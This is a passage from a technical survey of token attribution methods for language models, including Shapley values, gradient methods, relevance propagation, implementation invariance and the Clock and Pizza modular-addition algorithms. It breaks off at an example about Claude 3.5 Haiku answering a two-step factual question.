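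A prompt token's total score can hide opposite effects. A token that scores 2 for the first word of an answer and −2 for the second gets a total of 0. Researchers can instead score each output token separately, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for a translation system, where "morning" received most of the score for "Morgen" in the German output. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* groups input tokens into segments of a model's written reasoning and combines the scores within each segment. It measures a segment's strength with absolute values so that positive and negative scores do not cancel.

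The backward pass needs the model's weights and the intermediate values from the forward run. A user who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies cannot compute gradients, though they may still be able to compute Shapley values. With the weights available, computing gradients is fast. For one prompt on a single graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The backward pass can be faster because the program needs gradients for the embeddings but not for the weights. Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per point on the path. The number of points doesn't automatically grow with the length of the text, but a highly nonlinear model may need more. The translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points.

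### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, also uses a single backward pass but differentiates a different quantity. Let y be the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian Jₜ contains the derivative of every number in y with respect to every number in the embedding of token t. The token's score is ‖vᵀJₜ‖₂, where v is a chosen direction in the space of y. Computing all of Jₜ would take a backward pass for each number in y, but vᵀJₜ takes only one because it is the gradient of the single number v · y.

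There are three versions:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that determines the target token's logit, so it is the ordinary L2 gradient norm.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole next-token distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Moving y in this direction scales all the logits together and so makes the model more or less certain.

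Fisher Scope needs this indirect approach because the gradient of the obvious target, the divergence between the original distribution and a perturbed one, is zero for every token at the original input. The gradient vanishes there because the divergence is at its minimum of zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a dataset of stories and a dataset of translations. They set the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of embeddings to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best of the older gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients performed better in the other, on translations with Gemma-3 4B.

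Most of the gains are small. For Llama 3.2 1B on the stories, the combined measure (lower is better) was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random tokens. Choosing the best of three Scopes in each combination also gives them a slight advantage over two older methods. Fisher and Temperature Scopes still do surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct token as its target. All three Scopes are first-order methods, so they can miss an effect where the gradient is near zero.

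### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (April 2026), Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues try to detect such effects with second derivatives. They point out that integrated gradients can fail too. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is 0 everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so both inputs score 0, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the output is the same at both ends of the line and there is no change to attribute to the inputs.

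HETA's score for token i is

Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the information that reaches the final position through the attention heads, estimated from the attention weights and the sizes of the values those weights multiply. Sᵢ measures curvature using the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the target's log-probability. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the table would have about four trillion entries, so the program estimates the relevant parts with random vectors. Iᵢ is the divergence between the next-token distributions with and without token i masked. The default weights β and γ are both 0.5.

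One test disturbs the input according to the scores and measures the shift in the output. On this test with the model GPT-J, HETA got 10.3 and the best of nine other methods got 2.05. The combination of terms seems to matter more than the Hessian, since the full method averaged 9.78 over three datasets, while the Hessian term alone averaged 2.89 and the Hessian and masking terms without Mᵢ averaged 4.31. Results on a second measure are harder to trust. It subtracts the share of the scores on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one, so it cannot exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10.

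The argument for the Hessian also has a flaw, because the second derivative is taken at the input and is zero wherever the function is completely flat. Smooth functions help little, since the first and second derivatives of softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), are both about 0.000045 at z = −10. The masking term can detect a large change that both derivatives miss, but it requires another model run for every token. HETA's scores also have no sign and don't satisfy completeness exactly, and the method is limited to transformers because it reads attention weights.

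### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it replaces the chain rule with rules that researchers design for each type of layer. It starts with the value of the output, called its relevance, and divides this among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the tokens. The rules aim to keep the total constant at every layer. For a linear layer, the usual rule is

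Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a third whose relevance is 4, they receive 3 and 1. A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for activation functions such as ReLU, which pass relevance back unchanged.

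These rules alone do not remove saturation. In the example with an input of 2, ReLU(1 − x) is 0 and contributes nothing to the output, so x receives no relevance.

Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, and adds a rule for passing the weight's half back through softmax. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods' scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from film-review sentences. The average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. The paper also proves that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a model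 carries out a multiplication, even when the result is the same.

*AttnLRP* takes about as much computation as one backward pass. This is possible because, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, the program computes input times gradient as usual, but with modified derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalization steps. However, someone has to choose those modifications and may overlook a part of the model. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier rules for transformers ignored the encoding of token positions, so some relevance was lost. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes the rules less dependent on model design by attaching them to the elementary operations that differentiation software records, instead of to whole layers.

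## Why the same method can be applied to any model family

Researchers can compute Shapley values for a transformer, an older recurrent network or a simple list of keywords without changing the method. The argument that this works for every model has three steps:

1. The Shapley formula uses only the values v(S), which are the target outputs for versions of the input with some tokens missing.
2. Anyone who can run a model on altered inputs and express each output as a number can obtain these values.
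3. Neither the formula nor the runs require any knowledge of what happens between input and output, so the model's architecture does not matter.

The argument is sound, but its second step depends on how much access the researcher has to the model. Deleting a word works through any chat window. Blocking attention to a token, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do, requires control over the running model and makes sense only if the model has attention. Gradient-based methods instead require differentiating the output with respect to the embeddings, which standard software does automatically for any network made of differentiable operations. The researcher needs the model's weights but doesn't have to understand its architecture.

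### Three levels of access

Some companies let customers send prompts to a model and receive only text in return. MExGen, the method introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), turns each reply into a number using a "scalarizer", a function that usually measures how similar the reply is to the model's reply to the unaltered prompt. In one example, a model reads a passage about Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. After a few words are removed from the passage, the model answers only that she was born in Houston, and the scalarizer returns 0.4. Removing the relevant sentence makes the model reply that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

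Customers often pay for each run, so MExGen starts with large units such as sentences and divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. One of its algorithms fits a linear formula to the results and can work with five or ten runs per unit. LIME, the older method this algorithm adapts, uses thousands of runs by default.

The choice of scalarizer strongly affects the scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five text-only scalarizers with one that uses the log-probability of the original reply. The text-only scalarizers gave similar rankings of the parts of the input, with average rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with the log-probability ranking were only 0.43 to 0.58. One reason may be that deleting a word can change the probability of a reply without changing its text. If the deletion lowers the probability of the original reply from 0.9 to 0.6,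 a model that always gives its most probable reply will still give the same one, so the word has a text-only score of zero but a positive log-probability score.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available, because the resulting scores did well under every scalarizer used to judge them. But in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought a text-only scalarizer explained the model's summaries better, and 35% preferred the log-probability version. The researchers take this to mean that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. The survey is weak evidence for that, since participants could judge only whether an explanation looked right.

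*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text generation. This is true in one respect, because the Shapley axioms apply only after someone chooses a number to represent the whole reply.

A researcher who has access to a model's probabilities can use the probability of a chosen token or reply and needs no scalarizer. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which is about detecting whether a particular model wrote a text, reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not provide log-probabilities at the start of 2025. It estimates them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each next token appears. This is practical for common tokens. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.67, an estimate from 100 replies will typically be off by about 0.05. But if its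 probability is 0.005, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 replies contains it, which makes the estimate zero and its logarithm undefined. Estimating all 32 coalitions of a five-token prompt with 100 replies each would take 3,200 requests.

Access to the weights makes gradients available as well. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, has two wrappers for language models. One accepts five perturbation methods, including KernelSHAP, and the other accepts three gradient methods, including integrated gradients. Both require the model itself and its tokenizer. The perturbation methods could in theory work with outputs alone, but the code calls the model's functions directly, and a comment in it rules out substitutes. Much of the portability users experience therefore comes from a shared programming interface.

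*ABLE*, the largest demonstration, applied gradient times input to 239 open models from 24 families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, using the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. All of the models were decoder-only, which means they predict the next token from the preceding ones, so the experiment covers many families but only one general design. In a small test with eight Llama-2 models, a perturbation method separated related from unrelated models much as gradients did.

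For a closed model, *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses a smaller open model as a surrogate. The closed model writes the answer, and the surrogate computes how probable that answer is when parts of the input are missing. This requires far fewer requests to the closed model, but the scores measure what makes the answer probable for the surrogate. *ABLE* illustrates the risk with two models that give the same answer but depend on different parts of the question.

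### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical scores to functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives two reasons for its implementation invariance axiom, which requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attribution scores. The first is that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, a definition that does not mention the implementation. The second is that without the axiom, scores could depend on "unimportant aspects" of a model. A network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two different sets of parameters can produce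 the same function. Training may arrive at either set depending on its random starting point, which the paper considers an undesirable reason for scores to change. This argument is persuasive for someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but the differences between the two sets of parameters may be exactly what matters to someone studying how the model computes its answers.

Any method that uses only outputs satisfies the axiom. Gradients satisfy it too, even though backpropagation goes through every internal step. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies by 3 and then by 2. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the steps, so the gradient is 6 for both. Integrated gradients also satisfies the axiom because it only adds up gradients.

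### Why relevance propagation is different

In its usual form, relevance propagation (LRP) uses rules that depend on the type of layer, so the main software for AttnLRP has a separate modified copy of every supported model. *Always Keep Your Promises* lists these models as Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and Vision Transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains that researchers had already needed to design new rules for products and normalization layers to apply LRP to transformers.

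*Always Keep Your Promises* largely removes this obstacle. Its rules for 47 elementary operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. But a portable method can still violate implementation invariance. The paper's suggested rule for addition divides relevance between two numbers in proportion to their absolute values. Suppose the relevance to be divided for 3 + (−2) + 1 is the sum itself, 2. If a program adds the first two numbers first, the three numbers receive 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. If it adds the last two first, they receive 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

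Sundararajan and colleagues had shown the problem in 2017 with two small networks:

- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are equivalent. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. If constants receive no relevance, LRP's usual rule gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. LRP scores these equivalent networks differently because it replaces derivatives with ratios of finite changes, and the chain rule does not generally hold for such ratios.

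AttnLRP has the same fault, because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. (BlackboxNLP 2025) proved this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so the inputs' shares depend on which two are multiplied first.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
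| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients with a reference of zero give each input 8, whichever order the program uses.

They also tested the effect on a trained network that recognizes handwritten digits using attention without softmax. Without softmax, the program can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order and get the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, and You and colleagues say only that standard attention may also violate the axiom. Their proof does not cover the earlier variant CP-LRP.

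### Which function has to be the same

Implementation invariance applies to models that compute the same function, but methods differ in which inputs the models must agree on. For example, suppose a and b are each 1 if a given token is present and 0 if it is absent. The formulas ab and a²b then agree for all four combinations, but they differ between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0.5, ab is 0.25 and a²b is 0.125.

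Shapley values use only the four combinations of a and b. For both ab and a²b, the output is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so each token gets 1/2. Integrated gradients integrates the derivatives along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a and b both equal t. For ab, both derivatives equal t, so each token again gets 1/2. For a²b, the derivative with respect to a is 2ab, or 2t², which integrates to 2/3, and the derivative with respect to b is a², or t², which integrates to 1/3.

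| Method | Scores for ab | Scores for a²b |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |

Integrated gradients does not violate the axiom here, because ab and a²b are different functions of continuous inputs. But a language model only receives whole tokens, so two models could give the same probabilities for every possible text and still behave differently at the points between embeddings. Shapley values based on deleting or replacing tokens would be the same for both models, while integrated gradients could differ. Integrated gradients is therefore not guaranteed to be invariant when a language model is treated as a function of text.

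The scores can also depend on how a model stores its embeddings. Suppose a second model adds 1 to every number in the embedding table and subtracts it again before the first layer, so that it gives the same output as the original for every text. If a token's embedding was (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.5, 3), gradient times input gives −2 in the original model. In the second model the embedding is (3, 0), the gradient is unchanged, and the score is 1.5. Integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros has the same problem, because all zeros in the second model corresponds to all −1s in the original. Using a real token's embedding as the reference solves this, since that embedding shifts by the same amount.

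### When scores from different models are comparable

Running the same procedure on two models does not make their scores comparable. The most obvious difficulty is that their tokenizers may split the same word differently. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scored the same prompts in five models and found that the word "Sentence" had a lower score in GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens, than in the models that keep it whole. In another prompt, all five models split "Passage" and gave it a lower score than the unsplit "Question". Splitting a word would be enough to produce this pattern, though other differences between the models or words may have contributed.

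*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) discusses a similar problem with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and concludes that comparisons across tokenizers need a unit defined by the text. *ABLE* uses words as the unit. It spreads each token's score evenly over its characters, then adds up the characters' scores in each word, counting a space as part of the word before it. If "New York" is a single token with a score of 0.8, each of its eight characters gets 0.1, so "New" and "York" get 0.4 each. This works for English, but *ABLE* expresses doubt that it suits program code or languages that do not put spaces between words.

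Adding token scores together also works less well for Shapley values, because splitting a word into more players can change its total, as the example with "superb" showed. It is better to use whole words as the players in both models from the start. Another problem is that gradient norms depend on the scale of the embeddings. If one model's embeddings are twice as large as another's and its first layer halves them, its gradients are half as large even though the outputs are the same.

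Model families also differ in their chat templates, the markers that a program puts around a user's message, sometimes along with default instructions. If these are scored for one model but not for another, the scores divide up different totals. For comparisons, it seems best to keep the template in place but leave it unscored, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do.

Where possible, the reference input should be the same text for both models. Mask and padding tokens are less suitable because some models have no mask token, and padding tokens may affect each model differently. Even the same replacement text may be neutral for one model but not for another, so researchers should report v(∅) and v(N) for each model. The scores divide up the difference between these two values.

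Finally, both models need the same target on the same scale. Raw logits are a poor choice because adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities and log-probabilities mean the same thing in every model, but measures built from them may not. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine Shapley values into a measure of how much a vision-language model relies on the answer it would give without the image. They warn that average results are "not directly comparable across models", because the scale depends on each model's text-only answers. Yet they also compare four sizes of Qwen3-VL and conclude that larger models rely less on text alone. The averages were −0.197 and −0.172 for the two smaller models and −0.355 and −0.371 for the two larger ones. Their warning applies here too, since the four models have different text-only answers.

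Chen and Guo claim in *Shapley in Context*, from July 2026, that a feature's importance can be meaningfully compared across models. Their theorem concerns two models, f and g, with the same input and reference. If adding a feature raises f by at least as much as it raises g, whichever other features are present, then the feature's Shapley value is at least as high in f as in g. The proof is simple because each Shapley value is a weighted average of these increases, with the same weights for both models.

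The industry classifier described earlier meets this condition. Adding "AI" raises the probability of technology by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, and lowers the probability of finance by 0.13 and 0.49 respectively. But technology and finance are two outputs of one model. The other example compares the scores for "earnings" in statements about Amazon and Coca-Cola, which are 0.36 and 0.61, and both come from FinBERT. Neither example tests a comparison between model families.

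The converse of the theorem is false, because a word can score higher in f than in g without always raising f more. Suppose that adding a word raises f by 0.9 when a second word is absent and by 0.1 when it is present, while it raises g by 0.3 in both cases. The word's score is 0.5 in f and 0.3 in g, but deleting it from the full text lowers f by only 0.1 and g by 0.3. The theorem also does not put the two models on a common scale. If f rates sentiment from −1 to 1 and g from 1 to 5, the inequality can hold without showing which model is more sensitive to the word.

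Chen and Guo accept that it is generally invalid to compare the importance of different features in different models, such as gross margin in one and earnings in another. For the same feature, their theorem supports a conclusion about the order of the scores across models when the text, players, reference and target scale all match. To draw a conclusion about the effect of deleting a word, we need the outputs with and without it.

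*ABLE* avoids some of these problems by comparing patterns of scores. Its family trees use cosine distance, which depends only on the scores' relative sizes and signs. It was 87% accurate at predicting whether two models had a documented relationship, compared with 82% for the best other method. *ABLE* cautions that similar training data or objectives can also produce similar patterns, so similarity does not prove that one model derives from another.

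### Giving up portability for speed

Seq2SHAP, the separate network mentioned earlier that predicts Shapley values for vision-language models, shows what researchers can gain by using a model's internal states. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues introduced it in November 2026. To create training data, they run a model on many masked inputs and estimate the Shapley values by regression. The network then learns to predict these values from the hidden states in the model's middle layer and a measure of how far the model's full answer is from its text-only answer. For a new input, Seq2SHAP needs two runs of the original model and one run of the network.

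On one graphics card, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per input and KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions took 23.37 seconds, a reported speedup of 187 times. Seq2SHAP's combined measure of reliance on text correlated at about 0.99 with the KernelSHAP result on both test sets, although this does not show that every token's score was equally accurate. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions had slightly higher correlations and took 3.30 seconds. Seq2SHAP was about 26 times faster than that version. Neither speedup includes training time.

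Seq2SHAP needs a model's hidden states, so someone who can only send prompts and read replies can't use it. A researcher also couldn't simply move the trained network to another model family, where the hidden states may have a different size and encode information differently. Exact Shapley values are implementation-invariant, meaning they are the same for two models that give identical outputs on every masked input. Seq2SHAP loses this guarantee because it could predict different values for the two models if their hidden states differ.

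## How different mechanisms can receive the same scores

Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs work on almost any model, but this has a cost. The argument is short:

1. A token score depends only on the function the model computes, meaning which output it gives for each input.
2. Different mechanisms can compute the same function.
3. Therefore, a token score cannot tell which of those mechanisms a model uses.

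If two models compute the same function by different mechanisms, they get the same scores on every input, so scoring more prompts does not help tell the mechanisms apart. Any test that only compares inputs with outputs has the same limitation. Scores can still distinguish models that compute different functions, such as one that ignores a word and one that depends on it.

### Do scores depend only on the function?

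The first premise is true of Shapley values when researchers remove tokens by changing the text. It can fail when they block attention to a token instead, because two models with the same outputs for every text may respond differently to the blocking. For gradient-based scores, the two models must also have the same outputs for inputs between token embeddings, as the example of ab and a²b showed. Relevance propagation does not satisfy the premise even then.

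A score may not reveal the mechanism even when it depends on how the model computes the function. In the earlier example, AttnLRP gave scores of 6, 6 and 12 to three numbers that the model multiplies. Someone who already knew that the model multiplies them could work out the order of multiplication from the scores, but someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the third input matters twice as much as either of the others.

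### Can different mechanisms compute the same function?

The second premise is easy to prove for a network with two linear layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write the hidden state as h = W₁x and the output as W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. The following two networks are related in this way, and both compute 3x₁ + 2x₂.

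| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h₁ | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Hidden unit h₂ | x₂ | x₂ |
| Output | 3h₁ + 2h₂ | 3h₁ − h₂ |
| Output for the input (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Scores of x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Output for (1, 1) with h₂ set to 0 | 3 | 6 |

Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give these scores when the reference input is (0, 0). But h₂ raises the output of network A and lowers that of network B, as setting h₂ to zero would show.

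Networks have a lot of this freedom. Braun and colleagues chose weights that make a network's hidden states for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still performs its task perfectly. They also found that if a network has to tolerate noise in its weights, the similarities between its hidden states must reflect the task. Training that favors such networks would produce fewer mechanisms than are mathematically possible.

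Trained networks can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from gradient descent, the usual training method. The evolved network mostly keeps separate aspects of the image in separate parts, while the other splits single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixes them with unrelated concepts.

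Many algorithms can compute the same function, even a very simple one. XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". For the input (1, 0) and the reference (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1 for a and 0 for b under all 56 formulas.

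### The Clock and the Pizza

A well-known example of different algorithms for one task comes from modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that small transformers can use when trained to add numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Both algorithms place the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a is at angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number from 1 to 58. A network usually has several circles with different values of k, so two numbers that are neighbors on one circle may be far apart on another.

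The Clock algorithm adds the angles:

1. The model looks up the positions of a and b on the circle.
2. It multiplies their coordinates to find the position of a + b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer c. The logit of c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm works inside the circle:

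1. The model looks up the same two positions.
2. It averages them, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so each answer has its own pair of opposite "pizza slices".
3. It doubles the angle of the midpoint using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. It compares the result with the position of every c. The logit of c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

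Adding 10 and 3 on a clock face shows the difference. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions, which is about a quarter of the way from the center to the rim, at an angle of 15°. It then doubles the angle, which also gives 30°.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, which has no angle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although their sum is different. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite and get very small logits. The other circles compensate for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles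 it was 91.4%.

The two algorithms also need different components. Attention can do the Clock's multiplication because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Zhong and colleagues identified the Clock in a network with standard attention and the Pizza in one whose attention weights were fixed and equal.

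### The same scores for both, and for a table

Idealized versions of the two algorithms always give the correct answer a probability of 1. A third model has no circles and looks up each answer in a table of 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. The target output is the probability of the correct answer to the full problem. When a number is missing, the value function draws a replacement uniformly from 0 to 58 and averages the results.

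If only a is present, the random second number makes every sum equally likely. One of the 59 possible replacements gives the right sum, so the average probability is 1/59. The average is also 1/59 if only b is present or if both numbers are missing.

| Numbers present | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| neither | 1/59 |
| a only | 1/59 |
| b only | 1/59 |
| both | 1 |

Adding a first therefore changes nothing, while adding it after b raises the probability by 58/59. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes:

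φₐ = ½ × [(1/59 − 1/59) + (1 − 1/59)] = 29/59 ≈ 0.49

By symmetry, b also gets 29/59, and the two scores add up to 58/59, the full change in the output. The calculation relies only on the model always being right, so the scores are the same for the Clock, the Pizza and the table. They are also the same for all 3,481 pairs, so scoring the entire dataset would reveal nothing more about the algorithm.

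### What logits and gradients can reveal

One objection is that trained networks produce logits, and the two algorithms have different formulas for them. Suppose each model has one circle and the target is the logit of the correct answer. In the Clock, this logit is 1 when both numbers are present. It averages 0 when either is missing, because a cosine averages 0 around the circle. Each number therefore gets a score of ½.

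In the Pizza, the logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| when both numbers are present, and it averages 0 when neither is. With one number present the average is not generally 0, but it is the same whichever number that is, so it cancels out of the Shapley formula. Each number gets half of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For a circle with k = 1, the scores are:

| Difference between a and b | Score of each number in the Clock | Score of each number in the Pizza |
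|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 29 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Someone who scored many pairs could see which formula fits better. This does not refute the argument, because the scores differ only where the Clock and the Pizza compute different functions, with the logit as the output. Zhong and colleagues measured the same pattern directly in the logits, without any attribution method. Their "distance irrelevance" is the average variation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation among all pairs. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

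A large table could also store the Pizza's logits and so get the same scores. The pattern therefore identifies the algorithm only if there are other reasons to think the network uses one of these two.

For a more direct test, Zhong and colleagues compared a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza first averages the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, and the two gradients are equal. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. With one circle, its gradient with respect to a is (cos w(c − b), sin w(c − b)), and its gradient with respect to b is (cos w(c − a), sin w(c − a)). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which is 1 only when a and b are equal.

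The average similarity, which Zhong and colleagues call gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network. Gradients can reveal such differences even when two models give the same output for every pair of numbers.

However, this test depends on the directions of the gradients, and a token score reduces each gradient to one number. The L2 norm gives a and b equal scores in the one-circle Clock, where both gradients have a length of 1, and in the Pizza, where the gradients are the same. The relative scores of a and b therefore don't reveal the difference between the mechanisms that the full gradients show.

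### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with the remainders 3 and 10.

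The circles in a network do a similar job for 59, which is prime and so can't be split into factors this way. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on it, and the groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs for breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph. One program might store its data in a linked list and the other in a queue, but both carry out the same search.

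Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They plotted the inputs to groups of neurons in the first MLP layer of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. A true Clock should produce a ring, because it has already computed the position of a + b on the circle. Both networks instead produced a filled disc, which is what adding the positions of a and b gives. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found that neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separates those with standard attention from those with uniform attention.

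This is good evidence that the trained "Clock" network was not a pure Clock. Its gradient symmetricity of 33% is further evidence, since an ideal one-circle Clock would average 0 over all pairs. But the two kinds of network still differ. In their own statistical comparison, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a large difference in gradient symmetricity between them. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with standard attention respond to the sum of the numbers in a way that the simple disc does not explain.

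The second premise does not depend on this dispute. It requires only two different mechanisms, and a lookup table differs from the Pizza even at the abstract level that McCracken and colleagues prefer. The dispute does affect how much remains unknown in practice. If every network trained on modular addition learned the same algorithm, a researcher could infer the algorithm from the task, but that inference would rest on earlier studies of networks' internals, not on the token scores. The dispute also means that a claim about a mechanism should specify its level of detail, since "combines several circles" may describe two networks when "multiplies the coordinates" describes only one of them.

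Even full access to a network may not be enough to identify a single mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It contained 85 smaller networks that could each compute XOR perfectly, and each of these had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. In another test, they considered just two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network's responses to internal interventions perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its neurons. These results challenge the expectation that a mechanism has a single true description. Internal tests still have an advantage over token scores, because they can rule out many of the candidates that compute the same function.

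### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The same problem arises when large language models process ordinary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the correct answer, "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training.

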